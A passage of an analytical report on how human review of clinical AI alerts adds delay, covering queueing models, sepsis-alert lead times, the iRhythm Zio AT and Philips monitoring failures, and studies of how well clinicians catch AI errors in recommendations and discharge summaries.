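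| Alerts per hour | Average number already there when an alert arrives | Average time to release | About 5% take longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 11 | 11 | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

The third column follows from the second. At 10 alerts an hour, a new alert has five others ahead of it on average. Reviewing those takes 25 minutes, and reviewing the new one takes five more. Alerts queue even though the reviewer is idle for a sixth of the shift, because they arrive in bursts and idle time can't be saved for the next burst.

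To keep the average delay below the nine-minute break-even point, the hospital could send this reviewer only about five alerts an hour, leaving the reviewer idle more than half the time. At 10 alerts an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average delay from 30 minutes to about six, but the hospital would then have to include the extra salary in r.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out that many models of when software should defer to a person treat review as a fixed penalty, like r, and ignore the queue. Wang and Rachev include the queue in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026). In their model, software handles the cases it is fairly sure about and sends the riskier ones to people. Each case sent to a person delays every case behind it, so the best policy is to send fewer as the backlog grows. The best policy also sends more when the software becomes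 less reliable, but that is when reviewers are most likely to be overwhelmed. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

A hospital could apply the same idea to each alert separately. In the example, an alert should wait for review only if the reviewer is free, because even one chart in progress raises the expected delay to ten minutes. At 10 alerts an hour, about 45% would go out unreviewed and the rest would wait five minutes on average. Compared with sending every alert directly, this policy is about 6 units better per 100 alerts, while reviewing every alert is about 60 units worse. Wang and Rachev's results are mathematical, and they did not test the policy in a hospital.

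### Why the slowest reviews matter

If each minute of delay does the same harm, only the average delay matters, but if harm jumps at a particular time, the variation in delays matters too. Suppose a treatment stops working after an hour. A review that always takes 30 minutes never misses that deadline, but a random queue with a 30-minute average releases about one alert in seven too late. With a 10-minute average, only about one in 400 is too late. Going from 6 alerts an hour to 10 therefore triples the average delay, from 10 minutes to 30, but makes an alert more than 50 times as likely to miss the deadline.

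Real queues can have even longer delays. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, measured how long a University of Chicago hospital took to report scans that showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. During working hours, before the hospital adopted triage software, the median was 35 minutes and the average was 69. One scan in 40 took more than 425 minutes, or about seven hours. In the simple queue with the same average, one scan in 40 would take more than about 254 minutes. A hospital that used its median delay in the formula would badly underestimate the harm. Releasing overdue alerts by default would help mainly by cutting these very long waits short.

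### Putting urgent cases first

A reviewer can take alerts in order of priority instead of order of arrival. Radiology departments use triage software to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have modelled how much time this saves in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024). They assume scans arrive at random and reading times vary in the same way as in the simple queue. In the model, when the software flags a scan, the radiologist stops reading any unflagged one and returns to it later. The software does not change how long a reading takes.

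In the main example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan and 10% of patients have the urgent condition. The software detects 95% of these cases and correctly leaves 89% of the other scans unflagged. Both rates are averages for 82 FDA-cleared products. The software shortens the wait for patients with the condition by only about 2 minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, but by 36 minutes when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The paper's text gives "about an hour" for the busier case, but its summary plot shows 36 minutes. The lower figure must be right, because the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes.

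Priority ordering doesn't reduce the total amount of waiting. With the busy clinic's numbers, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes and unflagged ones about 49, and the average over all scans is still 40. Most patients with the condition wait much less than before, but the 5% whom the software misses wait 9 minutes longer.

The FDA team also estimated how much the saved minutes help patients with strokes caused by a blocked large artery. In the earlier trial data it used, about 3.9% more patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment came. That is roughly one patient in 400 per minute, which a hospital can use as a starting point for D(t). The figure applies only if reading the scan sooner brings treatment forward by the same amount, which may not happen if the treatment team is still on its way.

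The Chicago study tested the model against 11,252 scans. In working hours, the average report time for patients with a clot fell by 22 minutes after the hospital introduced the software, and the model had predicted 30. At nights and weekends it fell by about 3 minutes, which could easily be chance, and the model had predicted 2. This difference fits the theory, because the model's inputs imply that, with three radiologists, they were busy about 94% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times. The longest waits in working hours also shortened. One scan in 40 took more than 425 minutes before the software was introduced, and one in 40 took more than 199 minutes afterwards.

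This is encouraging but not a strict test. The hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available, so the researchers relied on colleagues who remembered three or four. The model's prediction was close to the observed saving with three radiologists, but with four it predicted almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because the manually entered scan time was later than the report time.

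Differences in workload may explain why other studies of similar software found different time savings. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found no significant saving and another that found a saving of 12 minutes. In a third, which looked at clots found on scans ordered for other reasons, the median report time fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours. Those scans had been waiting in a slow queue, so moving them forward saved much more time.

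Adding more triage software can lengthen the wait for patients whose condition none of it is designed to detect. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA model to several conditions and products. In one simulation, software flagged blocked brain arteries and one type of bleeding inside the skull, but nothing flagged a second type, bleeding around the brain. Patients with the second type waited considerably longer, even though the researchers had ranked it as more urgent than the first. Some of them were seen sooner, but only because the software wrongly flagged their bleeding as the first type.

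A simpler simulation used only the software for blocked arteries. At the setting that saved patients with blocked arteries the most time, patients with bleeding, which the software didn't look for, waited up to 15 minutes longer. If the software flagged too many scans, they waited about 50 minutes longer. No hospital data have confirmed these results yet, although the FDA has offered the simulation program to developers since May 2026 through its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*.

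A hospital that reviews alerts should rank them by both the level of risk and the time left to act. A patient with a very high risk of deteriorating within 12 hours can wait behind one with a moderate chance of a dangerous heart rhythm now. The hospital should also track what happens to the alerts at the back of the queue.

### Measuring time from when clinicians notice

Developers often report how long before an event their software raised an alert. This figure can greatly overstate the time available for review, because clinicians may already have recognized the problem.

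Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders a blood test. The software finds the order in the record and raises an alert at 15:00, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 21:00. The alert came six hours before the event but one hour after the doctor had started to act. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, express this as a sum:

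lead before the event = lead before recognition + time from recognition to the event

In the example, 6 = −1 + 7. Yang and colleagues prove that software can predict events perfectly and arbitrarily far ahead, yet raise every alert after clinicians have recognized the problem. In the case they construct, clinicians suspect exactly those patients who will develop the disease and order a test for each one, and each order triggers an alert. The predictions are perfect because they repeat the clinicians' judgments, and the lead time can be as long as the disease takes to appear in the record. The software uses no information from the future, so the usual checks for that error would find nothing wrong.

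The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Some evidence cited by Yang and colleagues suggests it is a real problem. An early version of Epic's sepsis model ranked a patient who would develop sepsis above one who wouldn't 62% of the time. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the figure fell to 47%, no better than guessing. In another study, of about 43 million hospital stays, models given only administrative data and the care team's activity did almost as well as published models that used the full record.

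Clinicians have noticed the same thing at work. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five doctors and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis software. An emergency doctor estimated that staff who relied on it would usually be "three to four hours behind" their own diagnoses. Doctors can see and question a patient on arrival, but the software needs vital signs and test results to be in the record first. Two of the doctors described alerts that came after they had diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Hospital policy still required staff to respond to these alerts. All six clinicians had come to ignore the risk score when making decisions.

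We can't tell how late the software usually is from six people recruited through personal contacts, and newer software seems to do better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. They used the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the time a clinician recognized sepsis. If no such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, they used the time the patient met the criteria. The table gives the median lead time for correct alerts.

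| Health system | Hours before sepsis criteria | Hours before clinician recognition |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 4.2 | 3.2 |

In Oregon, two thirds of the apparent lead time disappears. A 28-minute review would use 7% of the median lead time in Michigan but a third of it at Emory. Lead time also depends on the event chosen. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one model's median lead time was 1.4, 3.4 or 4.5 hours, depending on how the researchers defined sepsis.

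Even the right-hand column may overstate the head start. Clinicians were receiving the new model's alerts during the study, so some of their orders may have been responses to an alert. In those cases, the head start includes the time they took to respond. A doctor may also suspect sepsis well before ordering anything. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems, and they are the early emergency cases in which the interviewed doctors found the software slowest. The figures also cover only correct alerts. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

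After an alert is wrongly dismissed, staff often notice the problem themselves later, so M is the harm of waiting until they do. At 0.1 units per minute, an M of 20 assumes that staff would take 200 minutes to notice. If they would notice within 84 minutes, as at Emory, M falls to 8.4 and the break-even delay rises from 9 minutes to about 15. M stays high for patients whose problem nobody would notice in time, such as someone alone in a side room at night.

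True alerts about patients already in treatment also bring no benefit. Suppose half the true alerts in the example are of this kind, and the reviewer stops them as often as false ones because the chart shows the treatment. Only 15% of alerts would then be useful, and the break-even delay would rise to about 37 minutes. These late alerts strengthen the case for review but weaken the case for using the software at all. If three quarters of true alerts come too late to help, the hospital would probably gain more from faster data entry than from any change to its review.

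### What the formula omits

The formula assigns the same harm to every false alert, but the fiftieth in a shift probably does more harm than the first. An emergency doctor in the sepsis interviews already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour and said that further inaccurate alerts became "noise in the background". With alert fatigue, the harm from a false alert includes the true alerts that staff later ignore, so F grows with the number of alerts.

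Alert fatigue can reverse the result. Suppose that without review, false alerts lead staff to ignore 5% of the true ones, and that review prevents this. Staff who receive alerts directly then miss as many true cases as the reviewer wrongly dismisses, so the value of M no longer matters. Review is worthwhile if it adds a delay of up to about 20 minutes, even when a missed event is as bad as 50 wasted trips. But the reviewer may develop alert fatigue too, which raises s. A hospital would need to measure how often its staff respond to true alerts at different alert volumes, and few hospitals publish such figures.

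Putting every harm on one scale is also difficult. Wang and Rachev convert everything into money, including legal liability, the reviewer's pay and the cost of delay. That works reasonably well for card fraud, one of their examples. In a hospital, the harms include a nurse's wasted trip, an unnecessary course of antibiotics and a death, and they fall on different people. When a nurse leaves one patient to answer a false alert for another, the first patient gains nothing, and neither does a patient whose scan moves back in the queue.

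A hospital can avoid choosing an exact value for M by calculating the value at which the decision would change. With the example's other numbers, a five-minute review is better as long as missing an event is no worse than about 28 wasted trips. Most clinicians would probably put a preventable death far above that threshold, and a few hours' delay in treating a mild infection well below it. The staff who answer the alerts can make that comparison more easily than they can assign an exact value to a death.

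## What happens to patients when information is held back

The break-even calculation covers reviewers who add minutes to an alert, but some doctors have waited a week or more for a warning about a patient, for reasons unrelated to how quickly anyone read it. The best-documented case involves Zio AT, a wearable heart monitor from the US company iRhythm.

### How a Zio AT warning reaches a doctor

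Doctors prescribe Zio AT to adults who may have an abnormal heart rhythm, often because of fainting, dizziness or palpitations. The patient wears a patch on the chest for up to 14 days, and the patch records the heart continuously. Documents from the FDA (2024) and its inspectors show how an episode gets from the patch to the doctor:

1. The patient feels something and presses a button, or the patch detects a possible abnormal rhythm by itself.
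2. The patch sends that part of the recording by Bluetooth to a gateway, a small wireless unit.
3. The gateway forwards it over the mobile phone network to ZEUS, iRhythm's analysis software.
4. Staff at a monitoring centre review the episode and notify the doctor if it meets criteria the doctor chose in advance. For some rhythms, a doctor can ask to hear immediately.

After the patient returns the patch, the monitoring centre analyses the whole recording and issues a final report. An episode that the device failed to send would still appear in that report, but possibly more than a week after it happened.

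Human review comes only at step 4. Technicians can miss findings, as the comparison with DeepRhythmAI showed, but in the cases below they had nothing to review.

### The transmission limit

iRhythm limited how many episodes each device could send. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) to the company gives the limit as 100 episodes triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that, the device stopped transmitting the patient's data for review. The published letter blacks out the reason for the limit. iRhythm had designed the device so that patients would reach it only rarely, but complaints showed that they reached it more often than expected.

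A limit of 500 automatic transmissions over 14 days allows about 36 a day, or one every 40 minutes. A patient with 100 detections a day would reach it in five days and spend the other nine without automatic warnings. The limit was therefore most likely to cut off the patients with the most abnormal rhythms. False detections presumably counted towards it too.

FDA investigators inspected iRhythm's California factory in July and August 2022. According to the FDA's inspection form, the company had received 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes serious enough to require notifying a doctor. Because of the limit, iRhythm had not reported these episodes while the patients were wearing the device.

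One patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of sustained ventricular tachycardia, and the customer complained that the report came a week later. Another patient died after ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation, followed by pauses and then no heartbeat. The doctor had asked to be notified immediately of such events but heard eight days later. A third patient died after complete heart block, in which electrical signals from the heart's upper chambers no longer reach the lower ones. A week is 360 times as long as the 28-minute review in the invented ward example.

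A prompt call to the doctor would probably not have saved someone already in ventricular fibrillation, because brain injury accelerates within minutes. But 32 minutes of tachycardia leaves time to send an ambulance, and a warning about an earlier episode can lead to treatment before a fatal one. The investigators called the monitor a contributing factor in the first death, but the FDA documents do not show that either patient would have survived with a working alert.

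The 28 complaints can't be turned into a rate either. Someone has to notice that a warning is missing before they can complain, so the true number of cases may be higher.

Patients had no way to notice when a device reached its limit. According to their manual, the patch and gateway "do not flash or make noise" when working normally, and the devices gave no signal after reaching the limit either. Doctors got a small alert on a report when the device was near or at the limit, but iRhythm did not explain what the alert meant or how to respond.

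iRhythm replied that the limit was a design limitation rather than a failure to meet specifications, and that it would not add a visual cue. It also said that it notified doctors as the limit approached and offered a replacement patch. The FDA answered that doctors needed to understand the limit before a patient reached it, and that a limit reached more often than planned was a failure to meet specifications.

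The company's argument is weaker because iRhythm advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients", a change of use that the FDA said required a new clearance. The FDA had cleared the monitor for long-term monitoring of patients who did not need real-time warnings, for whom a report after a week might be acceptable.

A manufacturing fault may have made the problem worse for some patients. iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned gateways without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data. The investigators noted that the old data could use up the next patient's allowance. iRhythm promised to use only new boards until it had corrected the process.

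### Recordings held for billing details

The second gate was in ZEUS. If a patient's registration was incomplete, the device still collected and transmitted recordings, but nobody at the monitoring centre could read them. The FDA found that iRhythm had known about this since at least 2017.

The investigators reviewed 39 such cases. These included patients whose doctors had asked to be notified immediately of life-threatening rhythms but received no reports while the patients were wearing the monitor. In some cases, iRhythm had the patient's information and was holding the reports only because it was waiting for billing or insurance details. The records did not show that anyone had checked whether the delay harmed the patients.

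iRhythm's reply was that it needed the registration details to meet the requirements for independent diagnostic testing facilities, the category its monitoring centre belongs to, in connection with billing Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The FDA responded that this did not address the problem. A company may well need an insurance number to send a bill, but it doesn't need one to telephone a doctor.

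Some registration details protect patients. If the monitoring centre doesn't know whose recording it has, it may warn the wrong doctor about the wrong person. The FDA's investigators pointed out, however, that several required fields weren't needed to match a recording to a patient. A safer rule would release urgent findings as soon as the system has identified the patient and the doctor, and collect the billing details later. If the patient's identity is missing, staff could call the clinic that ordered the device.

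On 1 September 2022, iRhythm began a voluntary recall to notify doctors that monitoring could not begin until registration was complete. The requirement remained, but clinics that knew about it could complete the registration form before relying on the monitor.

The FDA also received information late, and a regulator has little chance of spotting the pattern behind deaths it hasn't heard about. iRhythm learned of both deaths on 25 October 2021 and had 30 days to report them, but the reports took about 11 and 13 months.

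### iRhythm since the warning letter

MedTech Dive reported in June 2023 that analysts at the investment bank William Blair, after talking to iRhythm's management, considered the effect on patients "manageable" and expected customers to keep using the company's Zio AT device. The FDA's database then held 46 reports of problems with the device, 31 of them published since the start of 2022. Growing sales could explain some of the increase.

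In October 2024 the FDA cleared a modified patch and gateway, again excluding critical care patients. iRhythm supported the application with laboratory and engineering tests but no clinical testing, so the clearance provides little evidence of how quickly doctors now receive warnings.

iRhythm was still under the warning letter in April 2026, according to MarketBeat's *iRhythm Technologies Q1 earnings call highlights* (2026). It is developing another monitor, Zio MCT, and hopes to obtain clearance for it in the first half of 2027. It intends to keep Zio AT as well, according to earnings-call remarks published by Stock Alarm.

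The company has also developed an algorithm that it expects to cut technicians' review time by up to half. iRhythm (2026) has since announced FDA clearance of its third-generation algorithm, apparently the same one. Faster review may get warnings to many patients' doctors sooner, but it would not have helped in any of the 28 complaints about the limit or the 39 registration cases, because technicians could not see those recordings in time.

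### Failures that look like good news

A similar failure at Philips lasted from July 2022 to July 2024. According to the FDA, the software behind the company's heart-monitoring service did not route some episodes correctly, so no cardiology technician reviewed them. In its recall database, the FDA attributes this to a disabled analysis step and lists the cause as "use error". Philips' *MCT update* calls it a software configuration issue and says the service is now working normally.

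The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025) notes that some of the missed episodes, including ventricular tachycardia and serious heart block, met the criteria for notifying a doctor. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths. Such reports don't prove that the device caused the harm, but the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

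A technician can't question a recording that never appears on the screen. Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a monitoring centre receives 1,000 episodes in a month, and its technicians review 990 within five minutes but never see the other ten. If the monthly report covers only completed reviews, every case will appear to have met a five-minute target. The centre would find the missing ten only by comparing the number of episodes received with the number reviewed. It could also send a simulated dangerous rhythm through the whole system each day and check that someone picks up the phone.

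When no warning arrives, neither doctors nor patients can tell whether the heart is fine or the monitor has stopped transmitting. Regular confirmation that the device is still transmitting would let them tell the difference, much as the green tick did at Penda. It could appear on a screen, so that it doesn't add to the messages people have to answer.

When a system detects that a device has lost contact, someone still has to follow up. iRhythm's system automatically opened a ticket when a gateway had gone 4 or 24 hours without contact, but the company did not review these tickets as possible complaints because it didn't consider them a problem. It later changed its procedures and agreed to review the old tickets.

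### Sepsis alerts confirmed within three hours

The heart-monitor cases show what can go wrong, but not how much harm a typical delay causes. The largest attempt to measure that harm for sepsis involved the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), software developed at Johns Hopkins University. When TREWS detects signs of sepsis, it alerts the patient's own clinicians through the electronic record, and a clinician confirms or dismisses the alert.

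The main study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The software had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, at about 14% instead of 18%. This is a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 9.4% to 27.0%). In a companion study, patients with prompt confirmation had their first antibiotic ordered nearly two hours sooner.

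The study cannot establish that slow responses caused about three deaths in every 100 patients, because nobody assigned patients to fast or slow responses. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at serious risk of bias because clinicians probably respond faster to patients who look sicker or have a clearer infection, and on better-staffed shifts. Good staffing and an obvious infection would make a fast response look more helpful than it is, while sicker patients in the fast group would make it look less helpful.

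The hospital department may matter too. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* is an interview study with 20 clinicians at a community hospital that used TREWS. When the study began, the emergency department had used the system for 11 months and the wards for six. If staff respond faster as they get used to a system, the fast group will contain more emergency patients, who differ from ward patients in many other ways.

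The reported benefit also looks large for the time saved. In the antibiotic study described earlier, treatment within an hour was associated with only about a 6% lower risk of death. The comparison is rough because the two studies define their groups differently. Still, either prompt confirmation also improved care in other ways, or part of the 18.7% reflects differences between the patients.

The comparison group is also a problem because it combined patients whose alert was confirmed late with those whose alert a clinician dismissed or never answered. A doctor who dismisses a true sepsis alert has probably misjudged the illness, and the patient may do badly because of that mistake rather than a wait for review. The study also can't show how much a short wait for review harms patients, because it counts an alert confirmed after 28 minutes as prompt, the same as one confirmed after two.

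Later research gives clearer support for sepsis alerts than for any particular response time. The same systematic review describes a before-and-after evaluation of a different sepsis model, which found a 17% relative reduction in deaths after adjusting for patient mix, patient volume, season and long-term trends. This design avoids comparing quick responders with slow ones, but other changes at the hospital could still have contributed to the reduction.

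The 2024 meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found lower mortality and faster treatment where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. It found no sign of publication bias in the mortality results, but substantial signs in the results on time to antibiotics. Small studies in which alerts saved no time may have gone unpublished, so the average time saving is probably overstated.

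Accidental delays could give a better estimate of how waiting affects patients. An alert that arrives just after five others waits longer for reasons unrelated to the patient. A hospital with enough records could compare these patients with others on the same shift and ward whose alerts arrived when the reviewer was free. Busy periods can harm care in other ways, so this comparison would be less reliable than a randomized trial, but more reliable than comparing clinicians who answered quickly with those who didn't.

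### Results that arrive after the decision

Even a few minutes can make a result useless if clinicians have moved on. Two emergency departments in Denmark use software to look for broken bones on X-rays. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the software's result took to appear after the X-rays reached the hospital's image archive. It took 8 minutes on average, with a range of 6 to 23. No person reviewed the result during that time.

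An eight-minute delay makes almost no medical difference to a broken wrist. But these departments try to move patients with arm injuries through quickly, and by then a clinician may have made the decision or asked a senior colleague. The display added further delay, because clinicians who already had the X-ray open could not see the result until they closed and reopened the image. Staff who looked at the X-ray immediately were therefore the most likely to miss the software's result.

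Of the 56 staff who answered a survey, 48 were satisfied with the software as a decision aid. But delay was the most common reason for not using it: 21 people cited delay, and 14 cited distrust of the result.

Specialists at the hospital review the emergency X-rays at a weekday conference. In February 2023, before the software arrived, they changed the treatment plan for 7.7% of patients. In February 2025, with the software running 24 hours a day, they changed it for 8.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jul and colleagues could not tell which patients' clinicians had looked at the software's results, so the lack of improvement may be due to late results, low use or the software itself.

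The tool adds a marked copy of the X-ray even when it finds no fracture, so a clinician who knows to look for the copy can tell a negative result from one that hasn't arrived.

At a school clinic in Los Angeles, teenagers filled in digital health questionnaires before seeing a clinician, and a sexual health app immediately emailed a summary of their answers. Vu, Zepeda and colleagues (2025) interviewed all five staff involved for *A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center*. The emails were separate from the clinic's main record system, and the delay came after they were sent, since staff usually read them at the end of the day. "By that time we already move on to the next patient," the nurse practitioner said, and added that some answers needed attention as soon as possible.

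The app was not a diagnostic AI, and the study covered one small clinic for three months and did not report that any patient was harmed. But better software would have the same problem there, because the clinic had one person at the front desk, one medical assistant and one clinician, and nobody was free to watch an inbox during visits. Putting urgent answers into the record the clinician already had open would probably have helped more than sending the email faster.

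### When nobody is free to respond

Even when an alert arrives promptly, the health system may have no appointment to offer. Price and Von Raesfeld (2026), in *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors*, argue that wearable monitors and AI now detect risks in minutes, while a clinical response can take weeks. The patient learns of the danger earlier but isn't treated any sooner, and spends the wait watching for symptoms and searching for information. Price and Von Raesfeld want hospitals to decide who will respond, and how quickly, before they turn on the monitoring.

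This is an argument, not a measured result, and it is probably too strong to say that early warning without early care only prolongs worry. A patient who knows about a dangerous rhythm can go to an emergency department when symptoms start. A clinic can also move that patient up its waiting list, although the warning does little if every patient on the list has one.

Staff may also be present and still not respond to an alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment from October 2026, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue, workload and the model's poor accuracy. It contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and suggests that their involvement contributed to better results. That is plausible,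 though the systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals. The comment also calls the TREWS study a trial, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

### Which delays a faster reviewer would shorten

The table sorts the cases by cause. It includes two from earlier sections in which people really were the bottleneck.

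| Cause | Cases | Would a faster reviewer help? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human queue | Lung scans in Chicago; crisis messages at Cerebral | Yes | Put urgent cases first or add reviewers |
| Administrative hold | Zio AT recordings awaiting registration | No | Release urgent findings before billing details are complete |
| Technical delay | Zio AT transmission limit; Philips routing failure; Danish fracture tool | No | Remove the fault or limit, and warn people when data stop |
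| No one to respond | School clinic; patients waiting weeks for care | No | Assign a responder before starting the alerts |

The TREWS patients don't fit in one row of the table because their alerts went unconfirmed for different reasons. Some alerts may have waited in a queue because clinicians were too busy to look, while other clinicians looked and disagreed.

Sending alerts directly, without review, could have helped in only some of these cases. It could have helped the patients with incomplete registration if iRhythm knew which doctor to contact. It would not have helped patients who had reached the transmission limit, because their data never left the device. The school clinic was already sending its messages directly.

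Where few responders are available, a reviewer who screens out false alerts may still be useful, but the speed of the review matters much less. Whether the reviewer approves an alert in two minutes or ten, the patient may still wait days for an appointment.

Removing a technical limit can also create a queue for human review. Without the cap, iRhythm's technicians would have received more episodes from the patients with the most abnormal rhythms. In the simple queue described earlier, an increase from 10 cases an hour to 11 doubles the average delay from 30 minutes to an hour. A company that lifts such a limit therefore needs more reviewers or faster review.

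These cases can't show that human queues are a minor cause of harm overall, because the FDA investigates faulty devices, while a technician's 40-minute delay on a busy night doesn't trigger a recall. The very long waits for some scans at the Chicago hospital became public only because researchers were studying triage software.

A hospital can find where its delays occur by recording four times for every alert: when the software produced it, when a reviewer could first see it, when the reviewer opened it, and when someone reached the patient. A long gap between the first two times suggests a technical fault or an administrative hold, and a long gap between the second and third suggests a queue. If most of the delay comes after the reviewer opens the alert, the hospital should check how long the review took before it looks for more responders. An alert that was produced but has no record of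 becoming visible to a reviewer needs investigating the same day, because nobody on the ward will know it exists.

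## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Human review is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches enough of the software's errors without dismissing many true alerts. Researchers have rarely measured how often nurses who screen alerts do either. Most of the evidence comes from clinicians checking advice, images or drafted documents. Their success depends heavily on the kind of error.

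### Trauma decisions against the clock

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim et al., 2025) tested AI support under tight time limits. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems, including surgeons and emergency and critical-care doctors, listened to 12 accounts of injured children, drawn from real cases. They decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each account lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had to decide within 30 seconds of its end.

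Three cases came with no AI support. In three others, a screen summarized the findings as they arrived and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six cases, the same screen also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment at the end of the case. The researchers scripted the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Clinicians decided correctly about 55% of the time without AI and about 65% with recommendations. After adjustment for the decision's difficulty and other factors, the odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with recommendations than with no support (95% confidence interval 21% to 170%). The odds were 26% higher with the summary alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study found no clear difference between the recommendations and the summary alone, and neither slowed clinicians down.

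Even the benefit of the recommendations is a little doubtful. The two screens were identical until the account ended, yet the answers clinicians settled on before then were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% in the summary cases. Later changes of mind explain only a small part of that gap.

Wrong recommendations did little damage, mostly because they came too late. In about a third of decisions, the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a wrong recommendation appeared after the clinician had chosen the right answer, the clinician switched in only 2 of 31 cases. In another 12 cases, a wrong recommendation appeared before the clinician had chosen an answer, and six of those decisions were right and six were wrong. Clinicians also kept their own wrong answers in 51 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation contradicted them.

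Nurses who read the chart before looking at the risk score would probably be less likely to accept a wrong score, but also less likely to correct their own mistakes when the score is right.

### Errors in discharge summaries

Doctors checking a discharge summary have more time, but they still miss errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at one children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a summary built from standard templates or one that a language model drafted and a doctor then checked. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

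Doctors removed 18 of the 22 additions in the drafts that the chart didn't support, but they caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. An invented finding may look odd to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion reads like ordinary text, and the doctor has to check the original note to notice it. For instance, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

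Because these numbers are small, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 60% to 95% for additions and from 11% to 50% for abbreviations, even if every error was independent of the others. Reviewers considered no discrepancy in the 117 final records seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations uncorrected. A hospital that judged the review by how often doctors made changes would have scored it highly.

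### Facts that never reached the summary

A reviewer can check what a summary says against the chart, but a missing fact leaves nothing to check. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten doctors in San Diego on 147 summaries that GPT-4 had written inside Epic's record system. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary omitted the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in a note the summary was supposed to cover.

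Kahl and colleagues state that omissions are harder to detect than inventions, which is plausible, but their study didn't test it. They didn't plant errors or count the ones doctors overlooked, and all 46 comments concern omissions that a doctor noticed. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, report inventions in 42% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and omissions in 47%. If the San Diego summaries had a similar mix, doctors there noticed omissions more readily than inventions. But the mix may well have been different, because the San Diego tool could read only a limited amount of text and sometimes skipped whole notes.

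*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from an experiment with planted errors. Doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the common belief that people are especially bad at spotting omissions may be wrong, or true only for some documents.

Software that checks notes is worse at catching missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI, gave language models a transcript and two versions of a note, one of them flawed. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version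 of this method found 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6% of complete ones. A human reviewer could work the same way by writing down what the summary must contain before reading it, though Fox and colleagues did not test this with people.

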